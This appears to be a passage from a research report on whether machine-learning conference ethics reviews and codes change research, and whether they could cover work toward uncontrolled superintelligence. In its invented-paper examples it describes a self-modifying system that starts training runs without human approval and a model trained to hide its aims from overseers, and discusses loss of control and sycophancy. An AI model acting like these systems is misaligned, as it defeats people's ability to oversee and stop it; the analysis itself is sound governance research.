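Nishi and colleagues also read the complete review histories of 25 papers. As long as reviewers could still raise their scores, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it. Later versions of the papers left out some of those concessions. Once ICLR had rejected a paper, its reviewers could no longer influence it, and the next conference's reviewers were unlikely to know what the authors had promised. The researchers therefore want authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

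The authors also had little reason to think that the ethical objection had led to their paper's rejection. In most of the 25 histories, only one of three to five reviewers raised it, and the others discussed technical matters. In at least one case, the reviewer who raised it gave the paper a 6, while reviewers who had not gave it a 4 or 5. An author who wanted the next version accepted had good reason to work on the technical complaints. Several authors treated the ethical concern as a disagreement about their discipline's conventions.

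Three authors agreed to interviews. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and thought reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third accepted several criticisms as fair, dropped one aspect of the work, and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. These changes were substantial by most standards, but the author still thought the main criticism concerned presentation and described peer review as "an editorial process".

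### What the 17% leaves out

The 446 papers are 24% of the 1,857 that ICLR rejected or the authors withdrew. The other 1,411 are papers that the search missed, papers that had not yet reappeared, and projects that the authors abandoned, some perhaps because of the flag. The second group may be large, because 44% of all flags came from the 2026 conference, whose authors had less than a year to publish their papers.

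The share of the 1,857 cases in which research changed after ethics review could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if no missing project changed, to 80%, if every missing project changed or ended. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 17% covers only projects that survived and that the researchers could find.

This gap is a particular problem for the argument about superintelligence. Authors can address a privacy concern by removing names from their data, but they could satisfy reviewers who objected to the aim of the work only by abandoning the project or turning it into a different one. If they abandoned it, there would be no later version to compare.

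The figure could also overstate the effect of flags. Authors revise papers for many reasons, and Nishi and colleagues had no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often authors add a safety evaluation or a consent form without a flag. In six of the 25 histories they read closely, the relevant practice was in place before the flag.

Some flags may have been mistaken, as Alikhani and Prabhakaran found some were at ACL's conferences, so some of the 217 author teams that made no changes may not have needed any. The flags also cover all kinds of ethical concerns, from consent to discrimination, and the researchers do not report results separately for each. Only four of the 25 histories concerned harmful applications, the category closest to work that might lead to a loss of control.

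The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR presumably accepted. A conference has more power over these, because it can make acceptance depend on changes. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted on ethical conditions in 2021 met those conditions. The 83% therefore reflects what happens once a conference can no longer set conditions for a paper, and probably understates what it can achieve before then.

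A better test of how ethics review affects projects would follow authors instead of papers. Reviewers flag papers so inconsistently that chance largely decides which of two similar papers gets a flag. To detect abandoned projects and changes of topic, researchers could therefore compare authors with flagged papers to those with similar unflagged ones, looking at what each group worked on over the next few years.

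### How reviewers and authors divided responsibility in 2021

Authors may mainly change their papers' wording because that is what reviewers request. Liu and colleagues analysed 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and found that 51% recommended identifying or discussing a problem, while 27% recommended doing something to reduce it. One ethics reviewer suggested adding a discussion of broader impacts to the conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". Another told authors that they did not have to fix two ethical concerns but should be able to explain how these affected their model's value.

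Authors who followed such advice would fall under "mainly wording" in the ICLR study, although they had done everything the reviewer asked. The two studies cover different conferences and years, so it is unclear how many of the 153 ICLR papers fit this description. But ethics review is unlikely to redirect research if reviewers mostly ask authors to add a paragraph.

Authors tended to place the danger outside their own work. Of the 231 impact statements that Liu and colleagues read, 33 (14%) attributed possible harm to malicious users, 41 (18%) warned about using the method in the wrong setting, and 18 (8%) claimed that theoretical work had no harmful effects on society. Authors who left the problem to practitioners often told them only to take care. Others left it to future research.

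Authors replied to 56 of the 96 ethics reviews. In 15 replies they pointed to the benefits of the work, in 12 they limited when it should be used, and in 11 they corrected a statement in the review. These can all be reasonable answers, but none requires a change to the research.

Liu and colleagues worry that impact statements could backfire, because authors who repeatedly write that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is a conjecture, since the researchers studied texts and not beliefs, but it is a serious concern for anyone who hopes that writing about harm will by itself make authors feel responsible.

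### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklist answers that EMNLP published with its accepted papers in 2025. They covered 3,214 papers, 1,809 in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, a second track for papers with a narrower contribution or less thorough evaluation. Their text once gives the number of papers as 3,124, but this is a slip, because 3,214 papers with 23 answers each make the reported total of 73,922 answers.

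In the main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work. Only 223 (12% of all main-track authors) seem to have answered "no", and about one in six of those left the explanation blank. The other 41% of authors presumably ticked "not applicable", which requires no explanation. Jinnath and Zhao treat a "no" as a claim that the work carries no risk, but some authors may have meant only that they had not discussed risks, which is what the question asks.

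Jinnath and Zhao rated 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" across all the questions as poor, judging by length alone. Of 2,074 explanations in the main track, 213 were empty and 721 had no more than ten words. They acknowledge that a short explanation can be good, and one they reproduce as an example has only eight words: "The artifacts are used with their original license." The empty explanations are harder to excuse, but they make up only about a tenth of the total.

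Many authors also contradicted themselves. For example, some said they had not used or created any data, code or models, then said they had documented them. The abstract gives the share of contradictory checklists as 6%, but the detailed results give 281 papers (15.5%) in the main track and 18.1% in Findings. The higher figures match the counts. EMNLP accepted all these papers, so either nobody noticed the contradictions or nobody thought they mattered.

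Some of the "yes" answers were also doubtful. Authors have to say where in the paper they discuss risks, and some pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical details. They may have had an incentive to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to language-processing conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a previous checklist were more likely to be accepted. An author who knows of this pattern has a reason to answer "yes", though the pattern may exist only because better papers earn more "yes" answers.

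ACL Rolling Review had hoped that publishing the answers would make authors take more care. The 2025 results do not show whether it did, because no answers from earlier years are public. Some authors may also have completed the checklist before they knew that colleagues would read it, since the announcement came in June 2025 and addressed authors who were about to take their papers to EMNLP. The results do fit a 2020 prediction by a respondent to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, who expected impact statements to become "pro forma with time".

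### Whether dismissing a risk is a fault

Jinnath and Zhao argue that authors who ignore the risks of their work violate the ACM's code of ethics. ACL Rolling Review is more lenient in its instructions. It expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, encourages authors to discuss risks if they can see a path to an application, and does not treat a "no" answer as grounds for rejection.

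The lenient view is right for many papers. A study of word order in a dead language, or a better statistical test for comparing translation systems, may have no risk worth discussing. If reviewers insisted on one anyway, authors would have to invent it and would learn that the question is a formality.

But a training method that makes language models better at almost everything is also foundational research with no particular application. Its risks are hard to describe because it has so many possible uses, and an author can tick "not applicable" for it as easily as for the study of word order. The 53% figure includes both kinds of paper. To find out how many authors had a real risk to report, someone would have to independently judge a sample of the roughly 960 papers.

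Jinnath and Zhao recommend that reviewers examine the answers about risk more closely when the paper discusses no risks. This would at least make authors defend the answer "not applicable", but it would help only if reviewers could tell which general methods are dangerous.

### Whether reflection changes later choices

Researchers who have had to consider how others might misuse a method may do so again when choosing their next project. Comparing two versions of the same paper could not detect this effect. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested that the 2020 statements might have been partly intended to influence researchers' choice of projects, and that interviews with researchers could show whether they did.

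Security research provides some evidence of this, but only from one person's account. A researcher whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed now uses the thinking behind a USENIX Security ethics section as a starting point for later papers.

The best evidence comes from a review done before the research begins. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (*ESR*, 2021) describe how Stanford University required applicants to a large AI grant programme to complete an Ethics and Society Review before receiving any money. Applicants write about a page on the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy then comments, and may ask for a further response. In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals.

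In a survey, 58% of researchers felt that the process had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those whom the panel had asked for a further response. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four named specific changes. One team reconsidered its main research question and made privacy central to a project on buildings and well-being. Six others were still at an early stage but expected some influence, and five saw none. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel asked about, so it was too late to change anything, as it is for most authors by the time a conference reviews their paper.

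One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it did not "want to be embarrassed" by missing an obvious one. This motive resembles the desire for esteem that McAdams says gives rise to norms. The prospect of review by respected colleagues was enough to prompt the exercise before anyone had criticised the project.

These findings should be treated with caution because researchers were reporting on their own behaviour, soon after the review, to a team that included the people who ran it. Outsiders did conduct the interviews, but some researchers had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The panel could also recommend against funding a project, which is a stronger threat than a conference can make at that stage.

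Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised that others could use it to design poisons. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. Stanford HAI hopes that these experiences will shape researchers' later work, but gives no figures on what they did next.

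An optional ethics review probably has less effect than a mandatory one. At Stanford, 37% of researchers whom the panel had not asked for a further response would go through the process again only if they had to. Two senior security researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that offered authors early advice on ethics but closed because few people used it. The researchers who most needed advice often did not realise that their work raised an ethical question.

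Even when people reflect on risks, they may not act on them. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants who read vivid stories of harm from AI reflected more often and more deeply on the risks of their own systems than a comparison group did. Afterwards, one participant's team added safeguards to its terms and conditions, while another participant changed nothing.

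### What colleagues come to regard as normal

A requirement that changes few projects directly could still change expectations in the long run. Security research has the longest record. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences for ethics-related terms, such as "review board". These were largely absent until the late 2000s but appeared in 22.3% of papers by 2024. USENIX Security did not require an ethics section until 2025, so most of these authors had raised the subject voluntarily or because a reviewer asked.

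The rise could also have other causes, such as the growing number of user studies in security research, which have always needed more discussion of ethics. The count also measures what authors write, which the ICLR study suggests is much easier to change than what they do. One senior researcher did believe conduct had changed, and told the interviewers that some questionable studies from 15 years ago would be impossible today.

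Researchers also learn what is normal from the papers that conferences accept. In 2021, a NeurIPS ethics reviewer objected to a paper that used the withdrawn dataset Tiny Images. According to Liu and colleagues, the authors agreed to replace the dataset and explained that they had chosen it only because a paper at ICLR that year had used it. Other researchers could still follow the ICLR paper's example after the objection.

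## Whether conference codes of ethics cover loss of control

Researchers learn what is acceptable partly from accepted papers, but conferences also state some of their expectations in codes of ethics. These codes are the obvious place to test the scope premise, that a venue's rules can name work towards uncontrolled superintelligence. None of the five main conferences mentions superintelligence in its code, but several have passages that could be read to cover a loss of control.

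### The areas NeurIPS names

In its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS lists eight areas of particular concern when authors consider the consequences of their work.

| Area | Subject | What NeurIPS asks or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Foreseeable harm, injury or death | Authors should consider it; NeurIPS refuses research that mainly aims to make weapons more lethal |
| Security | Security holes and serious accidents in deployed systems | Authors should consider the risk and take concrete steps against it |
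| Discrimination | Exclusion from services such as healthcare, education and credit | Authors should consider it |
| Surveillance | Bulk surveillance data | Authors should consult local law and not use the data to endanger people |
| Deception and harassment | Fraud, impersonation of public figures, hate speech | Authors should report the risk |
| Environment | Fossil fuels, consumption, greenhouse gases | Authors should consider it |
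| Human rights | Illegal activity; loss of rights such as privacy and liberty | NeurIPS prohibits work that facilitates illegal activity and strongly discourages work that could deny people their rights |
| Bias and fairness | Bias in models and datasets | Authors should check for it |

NeurIPS therefore bans work outright in only two of these areas. In the others, it mostly asks authors to consider, report or reduce risks.

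If governments prohibited the development of superintelligence, as the organisers of the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* want, research that helped somebody build it might violate the Code's existing ban on facilitating illegal activity. But NeurIPS does not specify whose laws count, and researchers who submit papers there work in many countries.

Reviewers use a slightly different list of eight categories on the 2026 NeurIPS review form. NeurIPS combined safety with security, discrimination with bias, and surveillance with human rights, and added three categories on research participants and data. A reviewer worried about loss of control would presumably tick "safety and security".

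### Two readings of the safety passage

NeurIPS asks authors to consider any cases they can foresee where "their technology can be used to harm, injure or kill people", whether directly, as a side effect or because somebody misuses it.

On a broad reading, the passage covers loss of control. An AI system that nobody could shut down might kill people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Many researchers have warned of this, so it is hard to call it unforeseeable. The mention of side effects also makes little sense if the passage covers only deliberate harm.

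On a narrow reading, "used" implies a user, and "their technology" means what the authors present in the paper, not what someone else might build with it years later. A foreseeable situation would be one the authors could describe in some detail, such as a soldier fitting their tracking software to a drone. This reading would exclude a more efficient training method, which does not injure anyone by itself.

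The security passage fits loss of control better in one respect, because it covers serious accidents and expects authors to act on them. But it concerns systems "deployed in real world environments", and people could lose control of a system during training or testing.

Most of the examples NeurIPS gives support the narrow reading, because they involve somebody using a working system to do harm. The *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) illustrated safety and security with the misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes. The Code's further reading includes an article on how AI for drug discovery could serve other purposes and a report on propaganda written by language models.

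*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, the recommended reading on safety, is an exception. This overview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides the problem of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems into robustness, assurance and specification. Specification means getting a system to pursue what its designers want, and a failure to do so is one of the main ways in which people might lose control of a very capable system. NeurIPS recommends the overview but does not require anyone to read it.

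The best evidence for the broad reading is in NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023). Under the heading "Governable AI", the guidelines state that designers should keep the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is very close to describing how to keep control. But they also acknowledge that most papers present general-purpose methods, whose harms are indirect, and that harm often results from the combined progress of many papers, so it is hard to blame any one of them. They include the principle that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery.

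The wording of the Code thus permits the broad reading, but a busy reviewer will probably follow the examples, which support the narrow one. Even a reviewer who accepts the broad reading can expect authors only to consider the danger, which they could do in a paragraph and then carry on with the work.

### What the other conferences cover

ICML adapted its rules from the NeurIPS Code but narrowed them by excusing authors from dealing fully with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. It gives weapons as an example of an application whose risks deserve a thoughtful discussion, but does not repeat the NeurIPS ban. Since it refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller account, it is unclear whether ICML would allow a paper on deadlier weapons. Its section on legal compliance lists eight practices banned by the EU's AI Act, such as inferring employees' emotions, and none involves losing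 control of a system.

ICLR's general principles come closer to covering loss of control. Researchers should carefully analyse the "emergent properties of systems", meaning behaviour that nobody specifically designed, and they have an additional duty to report signs of risks that might lead to harm. ICLR also names the Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up at a 2017 meeting of AI researchers, among the documents that informed its code. The Asilomar principles call for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves, but ICLR did not adopt that provision.

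Other parts of the ICLR code fit the problem badly. Researchers who cause unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible, but this requirement is little use if nobody can restrain the system any more. ICLR also describes the code as a non-prescriptive set of principles. It promised to review the code every year at first, but the last review it records was in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

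CVPR (2024) lists seven kinds of harm, from injury and surveillance to environmental damage, with examples of each. None of the examples involves a system that people can't stop. In 2022, CVPR encouraged authors to discuss consequences concretely "while avoiding excessive speculation". Advice like this spares authors from having to discuss far-fetched scenarios, but it also gives them a reason to omit a danger that nobody has yet fully observed.

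An open-ended list would make it easier to raise new concerns. ACM FAccT (2026) tells reviewers to look out for warfare, dangerous materials and harmful later uses, among other things, and its list ends with "other topics of concern". A reviewer could flag loss of control under that heading without stretching the meaning of any other. But a catch-all gives authors little advance notice of what the conference disapproves of.

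### Harm outside the current norms

The ACM code that the ACL conferences use is broad enough to cover loss of control. But ACL Rolling Review considers an ethical issue substantial only if the added risk of harm is "outside the current norms" of the field.

This test compares a paper with the rest of the field rather than with a fixed limit. Suppose each of a thousand papers raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. Together they would add about one in a thousand, but no paper would be riskier than the others, so none would count as having a substantial ethical issue. If every research group then doubled the risk it took, the norm would double too, and reviewers would still have no grounds to object.

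"Norms" could also refer to what researchers approve of rather than what they usually do. A common practice, such as padding a list of references, could then still violate the norms. ACL Rolling Review gives this reading some support, because it tells reviewers who cannot tie a concern to the code to consider whether the community agrees that it is an issue. But work on general capability currently fits the norms on either reading, since researchers in the field both do it and admire it.

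ACL Rolling Review adds that norms evolve. If most language researchers came to condemn work towards uncontrolled superintelligence, ethics reviewers could object to it under the current definition. The definition can help enforce an existing norm, but it gives reviewers no basis for starting one.

The remedies also suit other harms better than loss of control. ACL Rolling Review gives a sample ethics review of a system that could reveal, or wrongly suggest, that people are gay or transgender. The imaginary reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. If a paper instead described a way to make models more capable, that promise would not stop the authors' employer from using the method.

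### Three invented papers

It is easier to see what the codes cover by applying them to particular papers. Imagine three submissions:

- A training method produces an equally good language model with half the computing power.
- A self-modifying system rewrites its own training code, tests the changes and starts the next training run without human approval.
- A deception study trains a model to hide its aims from the people overseeing it, in order to test ways of catching it.

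The paper on the training method would pass ethics review easily. ICML would probably treat any danger from the method as a speculative use of a general-purpose method, and it would be within the norms of the field at ACL. The paper could present the method as good for society because cheaper training uses less electricity, and CVPR lists making models more efficient among the ways to mitigate harm. Yet a company could spend the savings on training a much more capable model, so this paper might do more than either of the other papers to bring superintelligence closer.

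The self-modifying system ought to attract more attention. Under NeurIPS's 2023 guidelines, a reviewer could ask how people would deactivate it. At ICLR, the authors should analyse the system's emergent properties, and at ACL a reviewer could argue that letting a system change its own training unsupervised is outside current norms. But no code forbids the project, and in each case the authors could respond with a paragraph on monitoring and an off switch.

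The authors might not see anything to discuss. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents automate machine learning for scientific tasks, states in its NeurIPS checklist that the work fully conformed with the Code because it did not require human subjects, access sensitive data or cover deployment in the real world. It adds that the datasets were public and licensed for research. This answer is reasonable under the Code, and a benchmark poses far less risk than the invented system. But a team that ran a self-modifying system only in its own laboratory, on public data, could give the same answer.

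The deception study is probably the most likely to get an ethics flag. NeurIPS associates deception in its Code with theft, fraud and harassment, which have little to do with this experiment, but a hasty reviewer might still tick the box for "deception and harassment" on the 2026 review form. An ACL reviewer could also find it unusual to deliberately train a model to deceive people. Reviewers already make similar mistakes. Alikhani and Prabhakaran list as a common misconception the belief that every paper about the ethics of language technology needs an ethics review.

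An ethics reviewer would probably approve the deception study, perhaps after asking how the researchers would prevent misuse of the model. The question is fair, since someone could use the same technique to make a deceptive model for other purposes. But questions like this mean the codes are more likely to delay research on preventing a loss of control than research that might hasten one.

### The ban on research to make weapons more lethal

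NeurIPS's weapons ban shows that a machine learning conference can declare a research goal unacceptable. NeurIPS probably added the ban while drafting the Code, which it adopted in April 2023. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021), which describes the earlier guidelines, presents injury to living beings only as something for authors to reflect on.

The reasons for the weapons ban are unclear. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) says that harm from machine learning is becoming more likely as the field has more effect on the world, but it does not mention weapons. The 2023 reviewer guidelines ask only whether a method could become part of a weapon, and do not explain the ban either.

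The ban is easy to apply to a paper that openly breaks it. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS gives a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons as an example of a clear violation. Because the prohibition is explicit, reviewers can alert the area chair to such a paper without requesting an ethics review. If a paper only fails to discuss how others might misuse its method, reviewers have to decide whether to ask for a revision or recommend rejection.

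But the NeurIPS ban covers only a paper's primary goal. Software that tracks small moving objects in aerial video can help a drone hit its target, and its developers can truthfully describe it as computer vision. Other researchers could say they want to make weapons more accurate to spare civilians. The ban thus excludes research with an openly lethal purpose but allows most research on the components of weapons.

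It is also unclear whether NeurIPS has ever rejected a paper under the ban. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS said that when it rejected papers for gross violations of the Code, it gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Those papers presumably had problems that the authors could fix. If the problem is the goal of the research, fixing it would mean doing a different project.

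### A parallel ban on uncontrolled superintelligence

A clause modelled on the weapons ban could read:

> We do not accept research whose primary goal is to build an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything without a reliable way to control it.

This clause is vaguer than the original. People disagree about whether particular weapons are more lethal, but they know roughly what "lethal" means. There is no agreed test for when an AI system is far more capable than people, or when a means of control is reliable. The clause would clearly cover a paper that announced a plan for superintelligence and dismissed the need for control, but few other cases would be clear.

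It would also be very easy to evade, and all three invented papers would pass. Authors could describe their goal as efficiency, better planning or automated science, and many would be telling the truth. Others could claim that their method of control was reliable, and reviewers would have to prove them wrong.

On the other hand, the clause would do little harm to safety research. The deception study, like nearly any attempt to understand or prevent a loss of control, has a different primary goal. The main exception might be a project that built a highly capable system to learn how to control it, and reviewers would have good reason to look at that closely.

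To catch more, a conference could name a dangerous feature instead of an aim:

> We do not accept research that presents an AI system able to change its own training without human approval, unless the authors show that people can stop the system and reverse the changes. This does not apply to contained experiments whose primary goal is to detect or prevent a loss of control.

This version would cover the self-modifying system, unless its authors could show that people remained in charge. It would also cover much harmless work, because researchers have long used programs that adjust training settings automatically. The conference would have to specify which changes counted. It would also have to define approval, since the requirement would ensure little human oversight if one person could approve ten thousand changes with a single click.

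Authors could split a self-modifying system across several papers, for instance one on writing training code and another on choosing between training runs, so that no single paper presents the complete system. They could also publish the method without disclosing that their company runs it unsupervised.

Without the exemption for safety research, the conference would refuse experiments on how self-modifying systems go wrong, which are the experiments that people trying to keep control would most want to read. But researchers who wanted to advance capability could use the exemption by describing their work as a safety study, and reviewers would have to judge their sincerity from the text. A mistake could harm the authors, because under the 2026 Code NeurIPS may revoke a paper's published status, notify the authors' institutions and share their identities with other conferences. Some safety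 researchers might avoid the subject or publish elsewhere rather than take that risk.

Neither clause would affect the training method. A rule against any large gain in general capability would, but it would also exclude much of what NeurIPS exists to publish, including methods that doctors and scientists use. The scope premise therefore holds for papers that declare superintelligence as their aim and, with careful drafting, for those with a few recognisable features such as unsupervised self-modification, but not for most of the research that could contribute to superintelligence without mentioning it.

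The draft rule about aims is the safer of the two for a conference to adopt. It would stop almost no papers, but it would rarely hurt an innocent author, and the conference would be publicly declaring the goal illegitimate, as NeurIPS has done with making weapons deadlier. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji described the Code as an initial version that would change to reflect the community's norms and values, so the rule could be added.

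The draft about self-modification would work better as a checklist question. Authors would report whether their system can change its own training without approval, and how people can stop it. An ambiguous case would then require a longer answer instead of a rejection, and safety researchers would not need an exemption.

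## Why reviewers catch harmful applications but not gains in general capability

A well-drafted rule still fails if reviewers cannot tell which papers it covers. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged inappropriate applications more often than anything else. They had no category for flagging a large gain in general capability, and probably few would have used one.

### A face-recognition paper and an optimiser paper

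Suppose a reviewer receives two papers. One describes software that recognises faces in blurry street video. The reviewer can easily picture who might use it and who might suffer, such as the police and the people they identify at a protest. The reviewer can also ask where the training photographs came from and whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than others. The authors can answer these questions from the work they have already done.

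The other paper describes a new optimiser, the part of a training program that determines how to adjust a model as it learns. It trains the same model with 0.2% less computing power. It could contribute to a loss of control only if a company adopted it, combined it with many other improvements and used the saved computing power to train a more capable model, and people then failed to control that model. The optimiser's designers would take none of these steps, and the reviewer could not name a victim.

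Conferences tell authors to treat papers with harmful applications differently from papers that improve general capability. In its 2026 checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to point out harm if there is "a direct path to any negative applications". A better image generator has such a path, because people could use it to make deepfakes. But authors need not mention that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help somebody make deepfakes faster, so a reviewer who lets a paper on such an algorithm through is following the instructions. NeurIPS also lists improving the efficiency of machine learning among the ways to mitigate harm. ICML asked about a direct path too, in its 2024 guidelines.

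Safety engineers would probably consider this test outdated. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain that failures in complex systems usually have many contributing factors, including indirect ones such as competitive pressure, so engineers no longer look only for a root cause. They use this point to defend safety research with indirect benefits, but the same reasoning would also count a paper's indirect harms against it.

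### Five hundred small gains

Suppose 500 papers, less than a tenth of the number NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each cut the compute needed to train a model by 0.2%, and their savings multiply. Training would then take 0.998<sup>500</sup>, or about 37%, of the original compute. A company with a fixed budget could train as if it had 2.7 times as much compute.

If a venue refused one of the 500, the remaining need would rise from 36.75% to 36.82%. If it refused half of them, the need would still fall to 61%. Each team can truthfully say that its paper makes no noticeable difference, and a reviewer who objected would seem to be blaming one team for the work of all the others. The reviewer could hold each team responsible for its share of the total, as people often do with pollution, but that share is a five-hundredth of a contribution to a disaster that may never happen, which is hard to weigh against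 an immediate benefit.

Authors can also argue that someone else would soon have published the same idea. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the field achieves a 0.2% saving about every 16 hours. Refusing the paper would delay progress by only about that long, even if nobody ever rediscovered the trick. This is a good argument against a single refusal, but it is weaker against a professional norm, because a norm would restrain other researchers too.

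The optimiser also has good uses. Cheaper training would help safety researchers with small budgets, or a hospital that wanted a model to read scans. The face-recognition paper could still contribute a method for sharpening video without the surveillance application, but the optimiser has no dangerous part to remove.

Reviewers are also short of time and have the wrong training. Prunkl and colleagues liken asking computer scientists to assess the social consequences of their work to asking ethicists whether a computer could feasibly implement a concept such as fairness. Ethicists might not do much better with the optimiser, because its consequences depend on what companies will build with it and whether they can control the result, which no discipline can yet forecast reliably.

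Finally, reviewers have good reason to welcome a paper that advances general capability. They score submissions for significance, and the field usually considers a method significant if it improves results on many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes benchmarks as an implicit competition that influences where effort and funding go. Under a norm against advancing general capability, reviewers would have to penalize papers for results they normally reward.

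Reviewers easily recognise gains in capability, because authors advertise them in their abstracts, but can't tell which gains will matter.

### Whether a few large advances matter most

Review would be easier if most progress came from a few big papers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how fast training is becoming more efficient. The compute needed halves every eight months, falls about fourfold a year, or falls about threefold a year. If the 500 imaginary papers all appeared in one year, their 2.7-fold saving would be close to the first and lowest of these estimates. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A tenfold gain would take about 1,150 papers that each save 0.2%.

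To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an older type of network, the LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. The 500-paper sum is therefore probably too high. If the savings from those papers overlapped to the same degree on a logarithmic scale, training would still need about 51% of the original compute, instead of 37%.

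Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two advances: the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. If this estimate is right, to slow progress, a venue would have had to catch a handful of papers in a decade.

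But those papers would have been hard to catch at the time, because the gains grew with the amount of compute. In small experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and it was an estimated 352 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important method may look unimpressive at small scale, or even make results worse. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer looking for dangerous work would have had little reason to flag it.

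The study may also exaggerate how concentrated progress is. Epoch AI points out that the study extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and argues that better training data probably explains much of the progress. Companies improve data through a lot of filtering, mixing and rewriting, which looks more like the 500 papers than the Transformer.

Either account could explain OpenAI's recent figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This could reflect a breakthrough, but in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI fixed some problems with large training runs and then applied two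 years of ordinary research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not an established one. If gw is right, a sudden leap can come from many pieces of work that each looked unremarkable.

### Questions for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers fill in an "x-risk sheet" about their papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Eight of the sheet's 15 questions concern the paper's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and general capability, and the last is for clarifications. On the sheet, authors name a way in which the work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks". They also tick a box if the work helps with any item on a long list that includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves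 repeatedly.

These questions address general capability far more directly than any conference checklist. But Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote them for safety researchers, who already care about the answer. If every NeurIPS author had to complete the sheet, reviewers would learn little from it, because most machine learning aims at better prediction or efficiency and almost all authors would have to tick the box.

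One of the completed examples shows how even careful authors can excuse a small contribution. It concerns *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped create. To speed up their experiments, the researchers made text generation more efficient in a popular software library. The sheet acknowledges that this contributes to capability research, but the box is unticked because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar speedups. This is reasonable for one paper, but all 500 optimiser teams could give the same two reasons.

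### Measuring whether safety work is really capability work

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tried to replace such judgements with measurements. They suspected that researchers and companies sometimes engaged in "safetywashing", their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and put the results on a common scale. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation could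 range from −100%, for opposite rankings, to 100%, for identical ones. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
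| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

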